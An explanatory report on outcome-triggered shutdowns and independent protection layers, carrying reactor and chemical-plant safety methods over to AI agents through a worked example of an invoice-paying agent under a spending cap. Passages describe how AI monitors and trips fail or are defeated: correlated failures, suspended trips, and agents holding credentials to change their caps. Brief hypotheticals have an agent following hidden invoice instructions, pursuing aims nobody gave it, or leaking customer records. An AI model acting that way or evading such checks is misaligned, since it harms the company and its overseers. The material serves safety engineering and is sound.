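# Outcome-triggered shutdown and independent protection layers for AI systems with unknown failure modes

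## What outcome-triggered shutdown is and how it differs from monitoring for causes

An outcome-triggered shutdown automatically stops a system when a harmful outcome occurs, or when the system enters the dangerous state just before it, whatever the cause. Nuclear reactors and chemical plants have had such devices for decades, and AI deployments now have similar safeguards, such as a cap on what a software agent may spend in a day. Cause-specific monitoring instead watches for a particular fault, attack, input or intention known to lead to harm. The choice matters for AI because nobody has a full list of a large learned model's failure modes, the particular ways in which it can go wrong. A safeguard that works without that list is worth having, but how much it protects on its own is harder to determine.

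The high-pressure shutdown in a pressurized water reactor is an example of outcome-triggered shutdown. Water carries heat away from the core under high pressure, and if the pressure rises too far, the pipes and vessels holding the water can burst. *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training manual, lists five events that this shutdown protects against: the turbine stopping while the reactor runs at 102% power, the condenser losing its vacuum just as the plant loses outside electricity, a feedwater pipe breaking, feedwater no longer flowing, and control rods withdrawing from the core. The reactor stops when its sensors show that the pressure has reached a set value, whichever of these events caused the rise.

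Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software, pay its suppliers' invoices. The payment service halts the agent once the day's total passes $20,000. The total might pass that limit because a forged invoice carried hidden instructions, or because the agent misread a decimal point, repeated a payment, or pursued some aim that nobody gave it. The service halts the agent whatever the cause, because it checks only the total.

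### Where the sensor sits

In both examples, a cause produces a dangerous state, which is a measurable condition that leads to harm unless something intervenes. The first harm follows, and further harm accumulates while the system keeps running.

| Stage | Reactor | Paying agent | Monitors with a sensor here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The turbine stops taking steam | A forged invoice carries hidden instructions | Loss-of-load trip; input filter |
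| Dangerous state | Coolant pressure reaches its set point | An unusually large payment waits to go out | High-pressure trip; limit on single payments |
| First harm | A coolant pipe breaks | Money reaches the wrong account | High-containment-pressure trip; alert on a disputed payment |
| Accumulated harm | Fuel damage spreads | The day's losses add up | Daily spending cap |

A trip is the halting of a system by a protection layer, or the mechanism that halts it. The reactor in the NRC manual has ten trips, spread along the causal chain. The loss-of-load trip fires when the turbine stops, well before the pressure reaches its limit, so it responds to a cause. The high-containment-pressure trip responds to steam that has already escaped into the reactor building, for instance from a broken pipe. Most of the others monitor a state of the running plant, such as power, coolant flow or the water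 level in a steam generator. The NRC's *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* lists a similar mix of trip conditions for a different reactor design. "Outcome-triggered" is therefore a slightly loose name for the industrial devices, because most of them respond to a dangerous state and, if they work, prevent the harmful outcome.

The daily spending cap is weaker in this respect. By the time the total reaches $20,000, some of the wrong payments may be impossible to recover, so the cap only limits the loss. A limit on the size of each payment acts earlier, but an agent that sends many small payments to the wrong account never triggers it.

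A sensor closer to the cause gives earlier warning but covers fewer causes. The loss-of-load trip, for example, prevents a large swing in pressure but does not protect against withdrawn control rods. The time to harm is the interval between the first detectable sign of danger and the harm itself. When it is short, a sensor late in the chain may be useless, however many causes it covers.

### The parts of a protection layer

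A protection layer needs a sensor, a decision rule and a device that stops the system. In the reactor, four separate channels each have a pressure sensor and a comparator that checks the reading against the set point. The reactor trips when any two of the four channels show that the same variable has passed its set point. Six small circuits, one for each possible pair of channels, check for this condition. When it is met, they cut power to a set of relays, the relays open circuit breakers, and the breakers cut the current to the magnets that hold the control rods out of the core.

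The two-out-of-four rule is a compromise between failing to stop the plant when necessary and stopping it when no harm was coming, which is called a false trip. The chance that the layer fails when the plant needs it is called the probability of failure on demand. With two sensor channels and a rule that either can stop the plant, one faulty channel can cause a false trip. With three channels and a rule that two must agree, one faulty channel can neither stop the plant nor block a real trip. But to test one of the three, staff have to put it in the tripped condition, and then either of the other two can stop the plant alone. With a fourth channel, staff can bypass the one under test and leave three to vote.

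Two other choices in the same design also apply to software. The circuit holds the rods up by supplying current, so a loss of power shuts down the reactor instead of disabling the shutdown system. The vendor, Combustion Engineering, also gave the protection system its own detectors and no inputs shared with the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the controls cannot affect the readings that trigger a shutdown. The equivalent for the paying agent is a payment service that keeps its own running total, refuses to pay when it cannot read that total, and takes no figures from the agent.

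The final device must bring the system to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain halted without causing harm. Inserting the control rods does much to bring a reactor to a safe state, provided that cooling continues. For software, the safe state depends on the task, since halting an agent between two linked payments may cause problems by leaving the second unpaid.

### From chemical plants to a general method

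Chemical engineers generalized this arrangement as the safety instrumented system, which consists of the sensors, logic and valves or switches that bring a plant to a safe state when a measured variable passes its limit. It is separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, appeared in 2003 and builds on an older general standard, IEC 61508.

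A companion method, layers of protection analysis, dates from the 1990s. Analysts take one cause and one consequence, and estimate how often the cause occurs. They then assign each safeguard between the two a probability of failure on demand, and calculate how often the consequence would still occur. The safeguards start with the design of the process, followed by ordinary controls, alarms, automatic shutdown, relief valves, walls that contain spills, and finally the local emergency services. A related NRC manual describes a similar sequence for reactors. Sprays and relief valves are used first to limit the pressure, the high-pressure trip comes next, and three safety valves open if the trip fails or the pressure keeps rising.

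Only some safeguards count in the calculation. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reserves the term for a device, system or action that can stop a scenario short of its consequence, and that neither the initiating event nor any other layer can impair. In other words, an independent protection layer can prevent the harm alone and does not share the failures of the system or of other safeguards. The entry names seven attributes, which in plain words come to these:

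- The layer is independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.
- It is functional: its action really does interrupt the scenario in question.
- It has integrity, meaning that its design and upkeep can deliver the risk reduction its owner claims for it.
- It is reliable, and works as intended under the stated conditions for the stated time.
- Staff validate, maintain and audit it.
- Access security keeps unauthorized people from altering or disabling it.
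- Management of change means that someone reviews each modification before it takes effect.

Several common AI safeguards would fail this examination. An instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $20,000 is not independent, because whatever makes the agent misbehave can also make it ignore the instruction. A spending cap in the payment service may fail on access security if the agent holds the credentials to change it. A cap that nobody has deliberately tripped has not been validated.

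The main threat to independence is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards, or the system and its safeguard, together. AIChE's *Common Cause Failure* includes cases where the initiating event and a safeguard share a cause. According to the consultancy Primatech, when several layers share a cause of failure, the analyst may take credit for only one of them. A second copy of the same language model, set to review the first one's payments, is an obvious candidate for this rule.

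The shutdown device trips whatever the cause, but the analysts who justify it examine causes one at a time. The set points in the U.S. EPR report protect the plant's safety limits and also support the assumptions of its accident analysis. A cause that nobody analysed will still set off the trip if it raises the pressure, but the trip may come too late if that cause acts faster than the ones the analysts considered. For example, the NRC manual describes some surges in reactor power that are too rapid for the pressure trip, so the plant has a separate trip triggered by power.

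### The forms both kinds take in AI systems

On the outcome side, four forms are common:

- An output filter reads what a model has produced and blocks it, or cuts it off midway, when it falls into a forbidden class.
- A spending or rate limit halts an agent after a set amount of money or a set number of actions.
- Automatic rollback restores the previous version of a system when errors rise after an update.
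- A robotaxi's emergency stop brakes the car when an obstacle is too close, whatever the reason the driving software did not avoid it.

Cause-specific monitors look further back:

- An input filter rejects requests that resemble known attacks or forbidden uses.
- A detector of unfamiliar data raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the data on which the model learned.
- A monitor of written reasoning reads the steps that a model writes out before it acts, and looks for a harmful plan.
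- A probe is a small classifier that looks for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity.

The output filter is the least clear example of outcome-triggered shutdown. Instructions for making a poison hurt nobody until someone follows them, so the filter responds to a dangerous state before any harm occurs and has to infer from the text what might follow. No instrument measures that the way a gauge measures pressure. The filter is often a learned model with its own failure modes.

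ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), gives the fullest engineering treatment of the contrast. The Bureau of Indian Standards published the identical text in 2024. The report argues that people usually can't verify how a model will behave on data unlike its training data, so detecting such data is useful. But simple boundaries on acceptable inputs are unlikely to find the gaps in the training data when the inputs have many dimensions. Tiny deliberate changes to an image can also make a model misclassify it. Internal signals, such as the strength of a network's activations, can mislead because a classifier can be wrong and confident at once. A monitor on the output catches bad behaviour whether the input was familiar or strange. This is the best general reason for placing the sensor late, though it is an argument from design, not a measurement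 of how much each monitor catches.

### Unknown causes and unmeasured harms

"Unknown failure modes" can mean two things, and an outcome-triggered layer deals with only one of them.

The first is an unknown cause of a known harm. The company knows that it does not want to lose money but not what might make the agent overpay. This is common with machine learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 acknowledges that the learned parameters of a neural network are often too complex for anyone to understand, analyse and verify, and that structured tests typically cover only "known knowns", leaving wider simulation and real-world testing to find the rest. In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, Rudy Belliardi (2026), the committee's secretary, adds that incidents with autonomous agents may not be reproducible, that audits may not be possible and that some risks are hard to quantify.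 A spending cap can limit the loss even if investigators never find the cause.

The other meaning is a harm that nobody thought to measure. Suppose the paying agent attaches the company's customer records to its messages to suppliers. No payment exceeds a limit, so the cap does not trigger, however well built it is. ISO/IEC take their definition of a safety function from IEC 61508. It is a function that achieves or maintains a safe state "in respect of a specific hazardous event", so somebody has to specify the event. In the same vocabulary, harm covers injury, ill health and damage to property or the environment, and a leaked medical record does not fit easily under any of those.

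Reactor engineers face the same problem and have largely contained it. A pressure sensor cannot detect fuel that overheats in one part of the core while the pressure stays normal, so the reactor in the NRC manual has another trip for local power density. Its ten trips guard three safety limits, two for the metal cladding around the fuel and one for coolant pressure. Engineers could write that short list because they understood the physics of how a reactor does damage. A comparable list seems feasible for an AI system with one narrow output, such as a valve position or a braking command. An agent with access to email, files, code and money can do harm in far more ways, and no one has a complete list for it.

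Broader measurements help somewhat with unforeseen harms, but they also cause false trips. A cap on all outgoing messages would have limited the leak of customer records even if no one had foreseen it. The same cap would also stop plenty of harmless work.

### What the standards offer

One of TR 5469's three subjects is the use of safety functions without AI to protect equipment that an AI system controls. In the simplest version, a back-up takes over when a monitor detects unsafe conditions. The back-up can be a conventional controller or a power-off. The monitor responds to potentially unsafe actions whether they result from internal or external faults. It may use AI itself, but then its designers have to justify its independence from the main system.

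A second design, the "safety cage", restricts the AI system to a range of actions that a conventional function has judged safe. Tight limits make the AI pointless because its behaviour then mimics the limiter's. Looser limits have to depend on the machine's current state and whether it can still reach safety from there, because a heavy machine keeps moving for a while after its command changes.

The classification scheme in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition shows what an engineer gains by separating AI from safety functions. ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods of risk reduction for Class III, the least analysable AI technology, where the AI forms part of a safety function or affects one indirectly. At Usage Level D, however, the AI is segregated and controlled so that it has no effect on the safety function, and the existing standards apply even to Class III. Level D is harder to reach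 than it looks, because the scheme gives raising or lowering the demand rate on a safety system as an example of indirect influence, which is Level C. An AI controller that often pushes a plant towards its limits raises that rate, so it falls under Level C even if the trip has its own sensors and wiring.

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, stresses that a technical report such as TR 5469 contains advice rather than requirements, although courts and other outside bodies do treat such documents as a guide to good practice. Ladkin also objects that the report's general picture of AI, an algorithm that queries a model and returns a prediction, does not fit adaptive control, where a neural network directly commands an aircraft or vehicle. The published text refers to a model and its parameters where Ladkin's quotation has an algorithm and a model, so part of the objection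 may apply only to a draft. There is little practical conflict, because Ladkin wants any safety function placed between the learned controller and the machinery it moves, which is where the safety cage sits.

A successor that will contain requirements, the TS 22440 series, is in development. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, the requirements will also cover non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and engineers are to apply them together with the existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC's project entry for Part 3 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period on a committee draft closed on 11 April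 2026. In late May 2026, Belliardi still listed all three parts as in progress.

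## How much risk an independent protection layer removes

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a method from the chemical industry, estimates numerically how much risk a safeguard removes. AI developers seldom have such an estimate. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in generative AI "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Analysts have probably completed several million LOPA calculations, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026). Bridges and Dowell, who led the writing of the first LOPA textbook in 2001, claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy for the method.

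### From demands to harms

A demand is an occasion on which a protection layer has to act. The analyst estimates how many demands arise in a year and multiplies by each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

harms per year = demands per year × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

The analyst then compares the result with a target frequency, according to slides from the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSL, 2016). If control failures would burst an unprotected tank once in ten years, and the company tolerates one burst in 10,000 years, the protection layers together may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

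Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks a year. Ten of those tasks turn dangerous and would end in harm without safeguards. The company's cause monitors catch 95% of events from known failure modes, but only six of the ten events come from those modes. The monitors therefore stop 5.7 events a year on average and let 4.3 through, of which 0.3 come from known modes and 4 from modes that nobody had listed. Even monitors that caught every event from known modes would let those 4 through.

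The company also has an outcome-triggered shutdown, or outcome trip, which works in time on 80% of events and lets 2 through. The trip does better than the monitors here only because so many of the events have unknown causes. If known failure modes caused more than about 84% of events, the monitors would do better.

When both safeguards are in place and fail independently, the trip stops 80% of the 4.3 events a year that the monitors miss, which leaves 0.86 harms a year.

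Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, rate AI safeguards in a similar way, dividing the probability of a catastrophe without the controls by the probability with them. The fleet's trip scores 5 on that scale. The controls on a simulated warehouse robot scored about 1.5, based on assumed rather than measured rates. Karim and colleagues multiply controls' scores only when the controls act on separate steps of a failure.

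### Integrity levels and the decay of an untested layer

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by their probability of failure on demand. The last column below applies each band to the fleet's ten demands a year.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Harms left from ten demands a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
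| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

A trip that works 80% of the time has a PFD of 0.2, which is too high even for level 1, the lowest level. The cause monitors have a higher PFD of 0.43. If the two are independent, their combined PFD is 0.086, just inside the band for level 1. The fleet would not earn a rating on PFD alone, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design a safety function.

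For hardware, the number depends heavily on how often staff test the layer. A shutdown valve can seize without anyone noticing, because it does nothing until a demand arrives. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides, derive the usual approximation. Suppose that hidden dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, and that staff test the layer at intervals of τ and repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the chance that the layer is broken is zero. It climbs to about λτ just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

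PFD ≈ λτ / 2

In one of their examples, a component has two such failures per million hours and staff test it once a year. That gives a PFD of about 0.009, within the band for level 2. If staff tested the same component once in ten years, its PFD would be between 0.08 and 0.09, and it would drop to level 1. Lundteigen and Rausand also calculate that the component would pass about 56 yearly tests, on average, before failing one. After so many passes, a manager could easily conclude that the tests were a waste of time.

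A software trip can stop working when the systems around it change. For example, an update might send payments by a route the trip does not count, or a credential might expire. Suppose such a change silently disables the fleet's trip once every two years on average. With yearly tests, the trip would not work about 21% of the time, and the fleet would have 3.7 harms a year instead of 2. With monthly tests, it would have 2.2.

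These figures are somewhat too pessimistic for the fleet, because the approximation is meant for layers that face less than one demand a year, and the fleet's trip faces ten. A real event would usually reveal a failed trip within a couple of months, after causing one harm, provided somebody investigated why the trip had not fired.

Tests also miss some failures. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming tests reveal every hidden failure is overly optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test can mean upsetting the plant on purpose, which may be dangerous. Slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2007) add a separate term for failures that only a real demand can reveal. If an engineer feeds the fleet's trip a false total of $20,001 and the agents halt, the test still does not show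 whether the real total includes every payment.

A layer's PFD has to cover everything that could stop the layer from working. Bridges and colleagues have found this the hardest rule for new analysts to learn, and their best example is the pressure relief valve. Several companies found that the valve itself had a PFD of between 0.001 and 0.02. But the ordinary valves on the pipe before and after it, which should stay open, were shut by mistake about 1% to 4% of the time, even with tags on them to prevent this. The committee behind a 2015 guidebook therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove that its own was lower. The fleet's equivalent is the switch that lets an operator suspend the trip for a busy weekend. If operators leave the trip suspended 3% of the time, its PFD is at least 0.03, even if its code never fails.

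### Faults that disable both layers

The figure of 0.86 harms a year depends on independence. Suppose that the cause monitors and the trip read the same activity log, and that on one demand in ten the log is missing the relevant entries. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, gives a simple model of such a common-cause failure:

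P(both fail) = q + (1 − q) × PFD₁ × PFD₂

Here q is the chance that a shared fault defeats both layers, and the two PFDs are the layers' failure probabilities when it does not. For the fleet, q is 0.1, so both layers fail on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.43 × 0.2, or about 18% of demands. About 1.8 harms a year get through, roughly twice as many as when q is 0. One of those 1.8 comes from the log alone, and improving the monitors or the trip would not remove it.

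This assumes that the 43% and 20% failure rates leave out the effect of the bad log. If the company measured those rates in service, they would already include it, and the total would be nearer 1.4. An analyst who multiplied the measured rates would still get 0.86.

Shared failures matter more when the layers are reliable. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three identical sensors, any two of which can shut down a plant, and assume that 10% of dangerous failures affect all three at once. Those shared failures then make up about 87% of the group's probability of failure on demand (PFD). By the same formulas, the three sensors are about nine times as reliable as one, but would be 57 times as reliable without the shared failures.

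The same arithmetic applies to combining many imperfect methods in the hope of making AI safe. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten independent layers, each with a one-in-ten chance of failure, would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If a shared fault could defeat all ten on one occasion in 1,000, the true rate would be ten million times higher.

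Using different kinds of sensor helps but does not guarantee independence. In Sakharov's example, collider monitors measure different physical quantities but may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam. The fleet would have the same problem if both safeguards called the same software to stop an agent. Bridges and colleagues have also seen companies count one shutdown system as two, which lowers the calculated PFD but ignores the logic unit that both halves share. They say analysts may not use the method when layers are not independent and must instead use a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent the shared part.

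### Why separate layers can still fail together

Two layers can share no component at all and still fail on the same occasions, because some demands are harder to handle than others. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the problem for a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. If the first channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and that raises the chance that the second channel will fail too. The correct formula has an extra term:

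P(both fail) = PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

θ_A and θ_B are the two channels' chances of failing on a given demand, and the covariance measures how far those chances rise and fall together from one demand to the next. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. For AI defences, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites one set of safeguards in which failures were positively correlated in every pair that researchers could measure.

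The extra term can be large for the fleet, whose monitors miss 5% of events from known failure modes and all events from unknown ones. Suppose the trip works on 90% of the known kind and 65% of the unknown kind, which is 80% overall. Then 1.4 harms a year get through both layers, compared with 0.86 if the trip worked on 80% of each kind, even though the layers share no fault. If the trip instead works on 70% of the known kind and 95% of the unknown kind, the overall rate is still 80%, but only 0.29 harms a year get through.

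The company therefore needs to know how often the trip works on the events that existing monitors miss. The trip's overall success rate is a poor guide to this, and the rate on missed events is hard to measure because engineers build their tests from the failure modes they know. An outcome trip doesn't need to recognize the cause of a failure, but like the reactor's pressure trip, it may be too slow for events that its designers did not consider.

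### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance in one kind of system. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

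Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail, however many demands it meets. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is not perfect. Their theorem is that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

The proof starts from the fact that the system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. It adds the conservative assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is fixed and does not depend on how hard a demand is, so the complex channel's failure on one demand gives no information about whether the simple one is perfect. The probability that the complex channel fails on a demand can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

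In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. If the complex channel fails in testing, for instance, the assessor may start to doubt whether anyone understood the requirements, and the simple channel rests on the same requirements. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for everything that could defeat both channels:

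P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessor's estimates. With plausible values of 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for P_A and 0.01 for P_B, the bound is about 0.00002, or two failures in 100,000 demands. Half of that comes from C, and better channels would not help much because guidance for British nuclear plants recommends against claiming a common-cause probability below 0.00001. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but the links between an assessor's beliefs remain a difficulty.

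A second version of the result fits AI agents better. One channel does the work, and a simple monitor watches it and raises an alarm or stops it. The rate of harm is then at most the working channel's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for parts they share. With ten dangerous events a year and a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the fleet could expect at most 0.1 harms a year, apart from shared faults. Most likely there would be no harms, but there is a 1% chance that the monitor has a fault, and then there could be as many as ten every year.

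The invented trip misses 20% of events, so it is certainly imperfect and p_B is 1. This theorem therefore gives a bound of ten harms a year, the same as with no trip. To get a lower bound, the company would need a trip narrow enough for engineers to specify and verify completely, such as a payment service that compares a running total with a limit.

### What false trips cost

If the fleet's trip needlessly halted an agent once in every 10,000 tasks, operators would see about 100 false trips a year and 8 true ones. Only 7% of trips would be real, because dangerous events occur once in every 100,000 tasks. For half of the trips to be real, the false-trip rate would have to fall to one in 125,000 tasks.

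Good cause monitors reduce the proportion of trips that are real. If they stop 5.7 events before the trip has to act, only 4.3 demands reach the trip, and it fires correctly on about 3.4 of them. The 100 false trips remain, so about one trip in 30 is real.

An operator who has restarted agents dozens of times after false trips will probably not investigate the next trip carefully. Sakharov warns that frequent unnecessary interventions can obscure genuine faults. If the fleet's operators dismiss one true trip in four, the trip's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, and the number of harms that get through rises from 2 to 4. False trips can therefore raise the real probability of failure on demand, even though the device works as before.

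*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that detects an attack when any one of its layers flags it. Each added layer makes a missed attack less likely but also brings its own false alarms, which add to the work of human analysts. The model includes a limit on how many alerts they can review.

The right threshold for a trip depends on what the other layers already catch. Suppose the company could raise the threshold, which would cut false trips from 100 a year to 20 but make the trip work on only 60% of events. On its own, the trip would then let 4 harms through instead of 2. The lower setting prevents two more harms but causes 80 more false trips, so it is worth having if one harm is worse than 40 false trips. With independent cause monitors also in place, the lower setting prevents only 0.86 more harms, so it is worth having only if one harm is worse than 93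 false trips.

Littlewood and Rushby give a general formula that adds the loss from missed demands to the loss from false trips. When demands are rare, only the first loss shrinks. A simple device that rarely has to act can therefore cause more loss than it prevents, unless its false trips are very rare or do little harm.

Designers sometimes weaken a layer in advance to avoid false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. The independent layer therefore depended on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood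 and Rushby guess that the designers did this to prevent false alarms.

### Simple trips and harms that are hard to measure

For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby proposed monitoring how the fuel was distributed among the tanks instead. An alarm on this would have sounded much earlier, and they think it would probably not have caused many false alarms. The theorem covers only whether a monitor does what its designers specified, not whether they specified the right thing.

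In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 met its specification and still made matters worse. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, had gone into a series of stalls and was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second. The monitor treated any roll that fast as implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data connection. It reset the connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a perfect monitor when the property it watches is a poor indicator of the danger. How well the property indicates the danger varies from one demand to the next, so assessors have to treat it as a matter of reliability, and the problem of hard demands arises again.

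Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make a strong case for simple trips on AI systems. Nobody understands in detail how a large learned model works, and external tests, such as having people try to provoke bad behaviour, give very little confidence by the standards of critical systems. A vet can judge an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate without knowing what every cell is doing. Engineers can likewise define a region in which a system is safe and use a separate, simple guard to keep it there. The approach works best where checking a result is easier than producing it. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect that running a second, different AI system alongside the first would improve safety, but they see no good way to show by how much in a particular case.

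The case is weaker for open-ended work. To catch a leaked trade secret, or a program change that lets attackers in, a monitor has to interpret language or code, so it is often a learned model, like the output filter. Nobody could plausibly claim that such a monitor is perfect, so the theorem does not apply, and the company must again estimate how often two imperfect systems fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of this objection, acknowledging that a general-purpose model's developers usually don't know where people will use it, which makes it hard to say what a guard should prevent.

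A company can use both kinds of monitor, but it should credit them with different reductions in risk. It can put simple trips on whatever it can count, such as money spent, files deleted or messages sent, and try to verify them completely. It can use a learned monitor for the rest. The learned monitor may well prevent many harms, but the company should not multiply its failure rate by those of the other layers until someone has measured how often it fails on the events those layers miss.

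### Demands from failure modes that nobody has seen

The fleet example assumed ten dangerous events a year, four of them from unknown failure modes. A real company would not know how many came from unknown failure modes. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes two ways to run the calculation, with either one initiating event for each hazard or several. Both require first listing the events and estimating how often each occurs. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), conventional risk assessment relies on well-characterized failure modes and on probabilities drawn from experience, whereas an AI system's capabilities can combine in unexpected ways.

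An outcome trip can act without a list of failure modes, but the estimate of remaining harm depends on that list being complete. Suppose the fleet has 40 events a year from unknown failure modes instead of 4, and the trip works equally well on all of them. The trip still stops 80% of the events it faces, but the monitors and the trip together, even if independent, now let through about 8 harms a year instead of 0.86. A company that assumed 4 events would underestimate its risk by a factor of about nine, even if it had calculated every PFD correctly.

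The trip's log gives some evidence of how often unexpected failures have happened so far, because it includes true trips that investigators cannot trace to a known failure mode. If a certain kind of event has not occurred in a year of 1,000,000 tasks, the company can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about three a year. This assumes that somebody would have noticed the event and that next year's models, tasks and attackers will be much like this year's.

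## When a stop comes early enough and leaves the system safe

The trip in the fleet example worked in time on 80% of dangerous events. To work in time, a trip has to meet a timing condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop + time to settle < time to harm

The time to stop is how long the halt command takes to reach the system and cut it off. The time to settle is how long everything already in motion takes to reach a safe state.

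An outcome-triggered shutdown saves time because it does not wait for a diagnosis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a sequence in which people detect a danger, understand it, decide what to do and intervene, but adds that automatic limits can act before anyone understands the problem. Human review is much slower. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses coding agents on its own software, with safeguards like those real developers have described. At this company, a person looks at a suspicious session about 30 minutes after it ends, so an agent that goes wrong early in a day-long session could keep working for hours unless an automatic check blocks it.

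Some of the delay is physical. A car with speed v, brakes that slow it at rate a, and a reaction delay t needs this distance to stop:

distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 71 metres to stop if it starts braking after half a second and slows by 8 metres per second squared. At half the speed, it needs only about 22 metres. Perez (2026) observes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, that no rule can shorten a train's braking time, but a speed limit can make that time short enough. Carlucci and colleagues ask for the equivalent in software, where the company would slow an agent down or hold back its outputs if it acts faster than its overseers can respond, until they catch up.

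### Harm that builds up and harm done in one step

A late stop is still useful when harm accumulates, because it prevents further harm. Suppose the paying agent sends a wrong payment of $50 every ten seconds. An automatic trip that halts it within a minute limits the loss to $300, while a person who halts it after 30 minutes limits the loss to $9,000.

When the harm comes from a single irreversible act, such as the agent sending $2 million to the wrong account, that act may be the first sign that anything is wrong. The time to harm is then close to zero, and a shutdown triggered by the payment would come too late. The company has to check the payment before it goes out. It can also lengthen the time to harm by having the payment service hold large payments for an hour, which gives the other safeguards time to work.

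*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same idea to code. Halting an agent after its code has reached a product may be too late, so none of its code can run anywhere important until it has passed review. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before the agent uses any tool, because early actions can leave the agent in a position it cannot recover from. For checks like these, someone must specify in advance which code or plans are acceptable. A plan can meet that specification and still do harm that nobody foresaw, so these checks lose part of the advantage of an outcome-triggered shutdown.

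### How much harm it takes to detect harm

Some harms are visible only in statistics. Suppose a medical chatbot gives seriously harmful advice in 1 of every 10,000 interactions, and an update doubles the rate to 2. Each victim looks like an isolated case. The company wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects a real doubling 80% of the time. If it already knows the old rate, a standard formula gives the number of interactions it needs:

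n ≈ (1.64√p₀ + 0.84√p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old rate and p₁ is the new one. The answer is about 80,000 interactions. Over that many interactions, the company would expect 8 people to be harmed at the old rate and 16 at the new rate. It would halt the chatbot if it counted 13 or more people harmed.

The detector can therefore signal a problem only after people have been harmed. About 16 people are harmed before the company can be reasonably sure that the rate has doubled, and half of them would have been safe under the old version. A test that can halt the chatbot as soon as the evidence is strong enough would need about a third fewer interactions on average, but 10 or 11 people would still be harmed.

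| Change in the rate of harm | Interactions needed | People who come to harm meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 16 |
| The same, but victims report only one harm in ten | 800,000 | 160 |
| From 1 to 2 in 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 16 |
| From 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 3 |

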